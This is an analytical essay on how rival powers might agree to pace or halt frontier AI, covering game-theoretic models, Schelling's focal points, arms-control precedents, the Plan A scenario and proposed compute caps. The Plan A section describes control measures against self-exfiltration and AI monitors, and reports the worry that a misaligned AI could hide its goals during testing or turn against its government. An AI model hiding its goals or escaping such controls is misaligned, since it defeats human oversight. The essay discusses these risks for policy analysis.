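Suppose again that the danger point is equally likely to fall at any of the next ten model generations, and that each extra generation is worth $1 trillion to the country that builds it. Each extra generation then adds a 10% chance of catastrophe. If X is the country's loss from a catastrophe, it has reason to hold back when 10% of X is more than $1 trillion, so X must exceed $10 trillion. A government that expected a catastrophe to kill most of its citizens would surely put X far above that. In the poker-chip game, X was only about 16 times what a player saved by withholding a chip. If X is thousands of times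 the gain from a step, countries can keep cooperating under much more uncertainty than the players in the laboratory did.

This holds only for governments that believe in the catastrophe. Players in the experiments knew the rules, but governments disagree about whether advanced AI would be catastrophic at all, and this doubt can do more harm than uncertainty about where the danger point is. If a government thinks there is only a 1% chance that any of the ten generations is dangerous, one more generation adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. X would have to exceed $1,000 trillion to deter that government.

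The gain from going further may also be much larger than in the experiments, where a player who withheld a chip saved less than a euro. A country that builds a more capable model may gain profits and military power, partly at its rival's expense. If a government believed that one more step would let it dominate the world, the gain from that step might be comparable to X. An agreement could then survive only a very narrow range of uncertainty, but current estimates of the danger point span a wide range, and proposed compute caps alone differ enormously.

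Two countries lead AI development, whereas each experimental group had ten players. The number of players does not appear in the formula, but with fewer players, there is less chance that one of them will spoil the outcome. In the 2012 experiment, two of the 200 players were enough to ruin the outcome for two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold. If one player in a hundred is unreliable, about 10% of groups of ten will contain at least one such player, compared with about 2% of pairs. The advantage of having fewer players shrinks if each government has to control several companies, or if other countries catch up.

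The dividing line is sharp partly because of the assumption that every threshold in the range is equally likely. People may instead think the danger point probably lies in the middle of the range and is unlikely to lie near either end. Another small step then adds the least risk at the most cautious stopping point, so the temptation to continue is strongest there. Self-interested parties would go past that point, but because each further step adds more risk than the one before, they would stop once the risk of another step outweighed its gain. This would be better than a race to the end, but it would leave a real chance of catastrophe.

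An agreement can counter this by attaching a penalty to each small breach. In the game with a range of 140 to 160 chips, a player gained €0.95 by withholding a chip and expected to lose €0.75, so a fine of slightly more than €0.20 per chip would have made withholding unprofitable. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have had to exceed €0.80. An agreement therefore has to rely more on its own penalties when people know less about the threshold.

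Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of this kind for the climate, modeled on those in the Montreal Protocol. This 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If losing trade costs a country more than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as the others do, even if it doesn't know how much damage the ozone layer can take.

### How large the feared loss has to be

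*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must seem before two rival powers would rather pause than race to superintelligence. Its model has no danger point. A country that pauses takes no risk of losing control of its AI, whereas a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers.

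The outcome depends on four things: how far one country is ahead, how much better it is to win than to come second, how uncertain the result of the race is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Depending on these, the two countries find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
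- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. This is the coordination game.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because the risk outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
- In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the one behind races, hoping to overtake it.

If two equally advanced countries in a winner-takes-all contest both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. This is worth 0.5 on a scale where a safe win counts as 1 and a safe loss as 0. With the paper's low setting for uncertainty, a country that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning, but there is a 15% chance that its win ends in catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as −C, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is the better choice when C is above about 1.6.

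These countries are therefore in Preemption if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, they are in Trust, and above that each would pause even if the other raced. Restraint is easier when winning has less of an advantage over coming second. If coming second is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

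Suppose one country has a clear lead, with an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival still races. An agreement between them would have to offer the rival something in return for pausing.

Anyone who believes that superintelligence might cause human extinction would put C far above 8.9, so the model supports the conclusion that a race is not inevitable. But in the model, both countries know C, while real governments act on their own estimates of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of growing concern among scientists and the public, but weaker evidence about governments, since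 the United States and China have still not accepted any limit. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The paper acknowledges its simplifications. Each country chooses only once, and it must either pause completely or race. It cannot advance at a moderate speed, the approach that supporters of pacing recommend.

### When the safe level is known but keeps rising

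*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published no more than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, includes that option. It models two companies that can set their speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a race at full speed). Safety research gradually raises the safe level of capability, which both companies can see. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below that level. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and becomes more likely the further that company is above the level. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

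Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as the safe level rises. Whether it pays depends on five quantities:

- g is the speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of a company's top speed.
- α is the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own capability increases.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability increases. It is smaller than α, so both companies earn more when they advance together.
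- r is the discount rate, which measures how strongly the companies prefer profits now to profits later.
- λ_eff, the effective hazard, sums up the danger of racing. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race just as unattractive as the real one, in which the danger may grow over time.

Suppose both companies stand exactly at the safe level. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at a rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today. If both companies pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but a disaster may end them at any time. This risk works like a higher discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(r + λ_eff − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

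λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Pacing is the better choice when the danger is at least as large as the extra growth the companies would get from racing.

A second boundary, at (1 − g)α, is higher because a company that slows down while its rival races gives up growth without getting any restraint in return. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in each unit of time.

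Below the lower boundary, the companies race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe level forever. Above the upper boundary, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the boundaries, pacing and unconditional racing are both equilibria. Each company would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. They can sustain pacing if both hold to the safe speed and each threatens to race from then on if the other departs from it.

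Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make pacing worthwhile. Funding safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as making AI safer. But if AI is already far above the safe level, waiting for safety research to catch up takes so long that the leading company prefers to keep racing. Delaying an agreement could therefore make pacing unachievable.

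The threat of a renewed race works only if each company can see what the other is doing, but companies often use a new AI model internally before they release it. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension of the theoretical model, a rival learns of an advance only after a delay L. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, pacing can continue only if the delay is short enough. When the effective hazard is above the upper boundary, pacing can continue whatever the delay, because a secret race would be too dangerous even for the company that won it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal AI models, as Amodei proposes. Secret advances pose a similar problem for governments that agree to a halt.

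The companies in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the people a disaster would harm, they would choose to pace at lower levels of danger. The model has a more serious limitation, which is that both companies know exactly where the safe level is. In reality, one company might think its new AI system is still safe while its rival disagrees. The rival would then see a breach and start to race, even though the first company believed it was keeping the agreement. A published limit that both could check would prevent this misunderstanding, even if it did not match the true safe level.

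## Stopping at a point fixed by convention

A published limit restrains two rivals only if each expects the other to stop there. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied where such expectations come from, mainly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wanted to know how enemies keep a war limited when they hardly talk to each other.

### Why some limits attract agreement

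Schelling began with small puzzles. In one, he asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, how they would meet someone in New York City if both knew the day but not the place or hour, and they couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. In another, 42 people tried to match an unseen partner's choice of heads or tails, and 36 chose heads. Of 41 people who had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 made two piles of $50.

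People choose noon for a meeting because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to others, even though it is no better than eleven. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

A focal point can settle a dispute even when it favours one side. Schelling changed the coin puzzle so that matching heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 players who would have earned more from tails, 15 still chose heads.

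Schelling thought that negotiators who can talk freely also end up at focal points. Whoever makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop, or the other side will expect another concession. Round numbers, equal shares and precedents are all such places. A car dealer who calculates a lowest price of $2,507.63, Schelling wrote, is practically pleading to lose the $7.63. The status quo is another obvious place to stop, since both sides already know it.

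The most conspicuous limit is often zero. Armies in Europe did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have settled on partial limits, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and Schelling granted that some of these might have made sense. But "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and when, while "'no gas' is simple and unambiguous". An enemy can easily see when an army starts using gas, but may not notice when it uses slightly more. Schelling made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The smallest do less damage than a large conventional bombing raid, but the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is easier to keep than a limit on the size of nuclear ones.

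A conventional limit partly addresses the problem of small breaches. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country risks little by taking one more step, because the step adds only a little danger. If the limit is a focal point, the country risks more, because the step also destroys the expectation that held the other side back, and there may be no equally obvious place to stop next. This works only if the other side notices the step and treats it as serious. A limit that is easy to agree on may also be set at a dangerous point.

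### Four limits placed on a continuum

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Nothing changes physically at 150 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had about a tenth of that yield, and seismologists could detect much smaller explosions. The two sides reached the number as a compromise after about a month of technical talks, and it was high enough for both to keep developing most of the weapons they wanted. They also delayed the limit's start until March 1976, which left time for larger tests.

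The limit held, although the treaty did not formally take effect until 1990. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. American analysts estimated yields from seismic waves, and the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet tests consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Because yields are hard to control exactly, the negotiators had agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as a matter for consultation, not as a violation.

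Political pressure eventually reduced this limit to zero. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. The treaty has not taken effect because too few governments have ratified it, but the only three countries that have openly tested since then, India, Pakistan and North Korea, never signed it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for stopping where things stand. The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at enormous cost. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that they stop building at once, scrap many ships and base their future limits on existing strength. This avoided a potentially endless debate about what each navy needed. The agreed totals for battleships and battlecruisers were 525,000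 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Tonnage was only a proxy for naval power, and there was no particular tonnage at which a navy became dangerous.

These totals largely held until the treaty expired, but the competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and the major navies promptly began building cruisers of that size. Italy and Japan secretly built some that were larger. The fixed ratio caused more lasting trouble. Japanese negotiators had wanted 70% of the American total and accepted 60%, after all three Pacific powers promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the region. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower figure. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed two years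 later.

The third limit had more basis in biology. Many countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. An American ethics board proposed this limit in 1979, and a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock made it influential in 1984. At around day 15 a structure called the primitive streak appears. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the start of an individual. But the Warnock committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no single stage is decisive. It heard arguments for other limits, including 17 days, and chose a number because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The British law of 1990 forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears and treats the streak as having appeared by day 14 at the latest, so an inspector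 only has to count days.

For decades the 14-day rule hardly restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 and 13 days and stopped only because of the rule. Pressure to relax the rule then grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer culture from its list of prohibited work and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's regulator has since backed the same figure. Only Parliament can change the British limit, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. The 14-day rule also doesn't cover the embryo-like structures that scientists can now build from stem cells.

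The goal of limiting global warming to 2 °C began as a rough judgement. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. The European Union adopted 2 °C as a goal in 1996, and nearly all governments did so in 2010. Climate scientists have not found a single threshold at 2 °C. They think some ice sheets and coral reefs may pass a point of no return at lower temperatures and other systems only at higher ones. Small island states, which face flooding well before 2 °C, pressed for a stricter goal. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to stay "well below" 2 °C and try for 1.5 °C.

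They have not acted accordingly. The average temperature in 2024 was already about 1.55 °C above its pre-industrial level, and the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century. Agreeing on the number did little to restrain anyone, because no country exceeds the limit by itself, and a government that burns more coal breaks no numerical limit of its own.

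So governments can agree on a number without a natural threshold to justify it. The test ban and the naval totals held for years because each limited a particular party's conduct but left it able to do most of what it cared about. A limit on AI would have to keep companies from doing what they most want to do. The history of the embryo rule suggests that governments could more easily adopt such a limit before anyone can cross it, but that years of compliance before then would prove little. These four cases are a favourable sample, though, because failed talks left no number to study.

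### Halting near the present level

Scher and colleagues want to stop close to where AI is now. They point out that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A limit that was too high could be disastrous, whereas one that was too low would mean only lost money and benefits, so they argue for a wide margin. Their limit on new training runs is below what some existing models needed, although people could keep using those models. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because vastly superhuman systems might then follow within months or a few years. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

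Waiting would also make an agreement harder to enforce, regardless of how close AI had come to the danger point. Governments can check compliance today because the chips for frontier models come from a few suppliers. As chips spread and training methods improve, a banned project becomes easier to hide.

In Schelling's terms, "no new frontier models" is much like "no gas" because it is simple and keeps to the status quo. But the present level of AI changes every few months, so a proposal to stop at it soon becomes a proposal to go back. Hughes had the same problem with half-built ships. Japan insisted on keeping a battleship it had just finished, and the United States and Britain then each demanded two more new ships of their own. Serious talks about halting AI at its present level would give companies an incentive to finish their next models before the freeze.

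Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would continue to raise capability under a limit on training. This research is much harder to monitor than battleships or chips. In his talk on an earlier draft, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Without the ban, competition could shift to algorithms, as the naval competition shifted to cruisers.

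AI Futures Project also wants an early pause, but as a first step before negotiating with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would be an early, visible sacrifice, and such sacrifices mattered more than proposals in the threshold game with unknown odds.

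### Halting at the level of top human experts

The deal that Lifland's colleagues would most like to negotiate has a much later stopping point. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out, year by year, a scenario of what they think governments should do, which they call Plan A. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, just before companies would have fully automated AI research. The two countries then raise their limits on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. They pause from about 2035 until 2040 at the level of top human experts, when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

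*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the pause comes at this level. Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself. He argues that expert-level systems are similar enough to current ones that current methods of aligning AI with human intentions might more or less work on them. If those methods fail, people can still control the systems. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. Other AIs would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander doesn't think any of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

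AI Futures Project also has a reason not to stop sooner, since it wants expert-level AIs to do the safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working alone. But a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might plausibly solve the problem in a few years. If they didn't, Plan A would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

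The authors don't want to reach that level too slowly either. Alexander mainly worries that the agreement would collapse before anyone had made use of it, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. China might also hide some of its chips. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually put dangerous AI within reach of many more people.

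Plan A's stopping point is therefore less arbitrary than the 150-kiloton limit. It rests on a prediction that people can safely use guarded, expert-level AIs and that the danger point lies above them. Kokotajlo warns that an AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so good behaviour under testing would not prove it safe. He sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out Plan A.

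Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, would rather shut AI development down. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer might be that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, and he doubts that people would listen. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future so far, partly because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut development down. According to Mowshowitz, Plan A expresses sympathy for a shutdown but doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that it would be hard to win support for and would not last.

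"As good as the best human experts" is harder to apply as a focal point than it sounds, even though everyone has some idea of what it means. Carlsmith warns against treating AI capability as a single scale that ends in superintelligence. A model might outperform every human programmer and still be worse than a competent manager at running a project for a year, so negotiators would have to decide which abilities count. The shared ceiling also has to rise several times before it reaches this level, and each increase would reopen the question of how far to go. Schelling expected this kind of bargaining over "some" to be difficult.

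### The case against any halt

Amodei's objection to a halt depends partly on how safe AI can become without one. Lifland reads the November essay as implying that careful companies and domestic rules could make the risk very small. He disagrees, because he thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. If Lifland is right, the United States would need an international agreement to get enough time.

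A halt also has a price even if every country obeys it. Advanced AI might cure diseases and prevent other disasters, and people would die while waiting for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed this trade-off from the point of view of people now alive, and Carlsmith summarises the argument. A short calculation shows how it works. Let

- p be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if companies built it today,
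- d be the amount by which a year of delay would reduce that chance, and
- m be the chance that a person will die of something else during the year.

Assume that safe superintelligence would remove most other causes of death. If companies build it now, a person has a chance of 1 − p of living to benefit. If they wait a year, the chance is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is better when

d > m(1 − p), approximately.

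Carlsmith puts m at about 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year. If p is 20%, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.6 percentage points. The result depends on how fast the risk falls as well as how high it is, so waiting gains nothing if safety research is making no progress, even when p is very high. Bostrom concludes that people now alive would benefit from a delay of a few years at most, and that the delay should come once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

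The answer changes if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future. Then m is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. Carlsmith uses 0.1%, which lowers the required reduction to about 0.08 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by either amount each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore favours a delay of at least a few years in a well-coordinated world. But a long halt that continued after safety progress had slowed would eventually do more harm than good, so Carlsmith criticises people who would keep AI development halted until somebody could prove it safe.

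The loss would also depend on where development stopped. Kokotajlo expects that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. But stopping there would delay the much larger gains that AI Futures Project predicts from expert-level AI, including an economy that roughly doubles every year.

Some opponents fear that a halt would never end. Governments have kept bans on human cloning for decades, and a public used to living without more advanced AI might see no reason to take the risk. Others fear that development would restart suddenly. Chips and ideas would accumulate during the halt, and companies might then advance faster than if they had never stopped. Because of this risk, Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy data centres built under the agreement if the agreement collapses.

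Carlsmith is more worried about the power needed to enforce a halt. A domestic regulator doesn't need to build models to stop a company from releasing one, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft it doesn't make. No neutral body could regulate the United States and China this way. A single international AI project, or one country with overwhelming military power, might enforce a halt instead, but whoever controlled the project or the country could abuse that power.

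Enforcement would also become harder each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a halt, so these times may be too short. Carlsmith expects a large coalition to be able to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that a halt of several decades would hold. This weakens the case for a very long halt more than the case for an early one, because the first years of extra safety research are probably the most valuable.

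### Who gains from a freeze

Two governments that both want to stop can still disagree about where, because the stopping point affects their relative positions. Suppose American companies have reached model generation 10 and Chinese companies generation 9. If both countries freeze at their current levels, the United States keeps its lead for as long as the agreement lasts. If they adopt a common limit of 10, American companies have to stop at once and Chinese companies can catch up. If the common limit is 14, the United States stays ahead until Chinese companies also reach 14.

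A Chinese government that worried about AI would therefore have reason to prefer a common limit to a freeze in place. Alexander argues in favour of Plan A that China is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their own proposal, but suggest that the lead is worth less than it seems, since an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

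The United States might try to keep its lead by insisting on a freeze in place, but Carlsmith points out that such a freeze would be hard to lift. Before approving a more advanced model, an international body would have to examine how its developers built it and made it safe. If some of the examiners worked for China, openly or secretly, American companies would have to assume that their methods would leak. The companies could keep those methods secret under a permanent freeze, but ending a freeze safely would probably require sharing them.

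A leader may also want to stop late if it doubts that others will stop at all. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that if no global pause is possible, cautious companies with a six-month lead should spend those six months on safety research, but only at the last moment before their rivals catch up. By then they could use AI that is very close to superintelligence to do the research. Under a global agreement, Alexander would prefer a pause lasting decades. A company's best stopping point can therefore depend on whether it expects an agreement, and rivals could easily mistake a cautious company's plan to stop late for a plan to win.

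Equal AI would not make countries equally powerful, because one might use it more widely. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one (2.5¹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Plan A therefore also limits how fast countries may grow with the help of AI. Just as the naval negotiators could trade battleships for fortifications, AI negotiators would have to bargain over chips, growth and access to models as well as the stopping point.

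The governments may also want different things from AI. In Plan A, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2037, and the rest live comfortably on a share of the wealth that AI produces. A government that trusted this arrangement would have a reason to continue to the expert level. One that feared mass unemployment might prefer to stop sooner, even if it thought the risk of extinction was negligible. Scher and colleagues welcome support for a halt from people who don't share their fear of losing control of AI. Such people could help bring about an early agreement, but those worried about unemployment would have less reason to keep the agreement once governments had found ways to deal with that problem.

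### The comparison with US–Soviet arms talks

When Rodriguez asked how relations between the United States and China compare with US-Soviet relations at the time the two superpowers agreed to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Kokotajlo described the earlier diplomacy as the leading power restraining itself to get a deal. That only partly fits the historical record, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mostly preserved the superpowers' advantage. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the superpowers kept theirs and could go on building more. Article VI committed the superpowers only to negotiate in good faith about ending the arms race and disarming.

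In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, because the plan required it to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while its rival still had the weapons and knew how to make them. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The Chinese government might object in the same way to an AI freeze that took effect while American companies were ahead.

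The superpowers agreed on numerical limits only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. Their Interim Agreement of 1972 was a freeze that barred both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. A protocol capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more warheads because it had learned to put several on one missile. Many members of Congress objected to the unequal numbers, and Congress asked for equal limits in any future treaty. In 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. This limit was higher than the freeze, which had been the quickest to agree on, but it was easier to defend at home because it was equal.

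The American lead in multiple warheads is a closer parallel to today's lead in AI. The United States did not give up these warheads in the 1972 agreement, and the Soviet Union began testing its own the next year. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences. The episode supports Kokotajlo's advice that a leader should bargain with its advantage while it still has one, though it also shows how reluctant a leader can be to do this.

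Kokotajlo considers the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War a better model for Plan A than a treaty. American and Soviet officials planned the war together for years, although the Soviet Union had recently cooperated with Nazi Germany and was spying on the American bomb project. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither ally needed persuading that the danger was real. The American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed that advanced AI threatens them both. The American-Soviet cooperation also broke down soon after Germany was defeated.

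Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, a government's own advanced AIs would more likely than not turn against it. Governments that believed this would have a reason for restraint that the nuclear powers lacked, since those powers could usually rely on their own bombs not to turn against them. A leading country that shared Kokotajlo's view would gain some safety from stopping even if its rival caught up.

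## Limits on training compute

Negotiators could avoid arguing over what counts as expert-level AI by limiting the inputs to training instead of the model's capabilities. Most detailed draft agreements for an international halt therefore include a compute cap, which bans training runs that use more than a stated number of operations.

### Why drafters choose compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but evaluators can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Governments can limit compute earlier, because developers have to decide roughly how much they will use before they book the chips. An inspector who sees the plan can estimate the compute for pre-training, in FLOP, as about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training a network with 60 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens, for example, takes about 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (2.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

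A cap on training compute also applies whatever the danger turns out to be. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that evaluators cannot test for dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also considers measures other than compute, such as how fast chips can read from memory. These give a better idea of what a data centre can train, but they are too complicated to serve as a clear trigger.

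The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He says both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Anyone can copy software and send it abroad for almost nothing, but AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could watch most production at a handful of sites.

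Aguirre acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. A cap can therefore fail if a model is more capable than its compute suggests, or if a model with modest capabilities is still dangerous.

### The numbers in the MIRI draft

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times that much compute to train. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they don't expect models trained within it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

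A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall the released models, but they could stop developers from improving them much. This is a reason to set a separate limit for existing models, but it doesn't explain why that limit should be 10²³ FLOP.

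Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show inspectors the training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. It could use only methods on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Models trained with so little compute have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident.

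Scher and colleagues matched this lower limit to what a small cluster can do in about a week. Their unit is the H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. One H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit format, which stores numbers less precisely to save time. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they reach half their top speed:

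speed of 16 chips ≈ 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

time to reach 10²² FLOP ≈ 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The same 16 chips would take 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring limit undetected but would struggle to exceed the limit above which training is banned.

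Governments would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and bring it into a monitored facility within 120 days. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, and think it might later need to fall to eight.

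### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI, four of which give numbers. One of these is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others that would channel frontier development through a single international body. Two of the plans also cap computing speed, which limits how much a company can do with a model after training it.

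| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny, so the table makes their proposal look firmer than it is. Without that figure, the proposed limits still range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

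The proposed limits differ mainly because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to keep new models behind the existing frontier. Aguirre wants a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and chose 10²⁷ FLOP because no developer had yet used that much. Below this level, Aguirre relies on licences and on making companies liable for harm. He concedes that the cap might still allow some dangerous systems.

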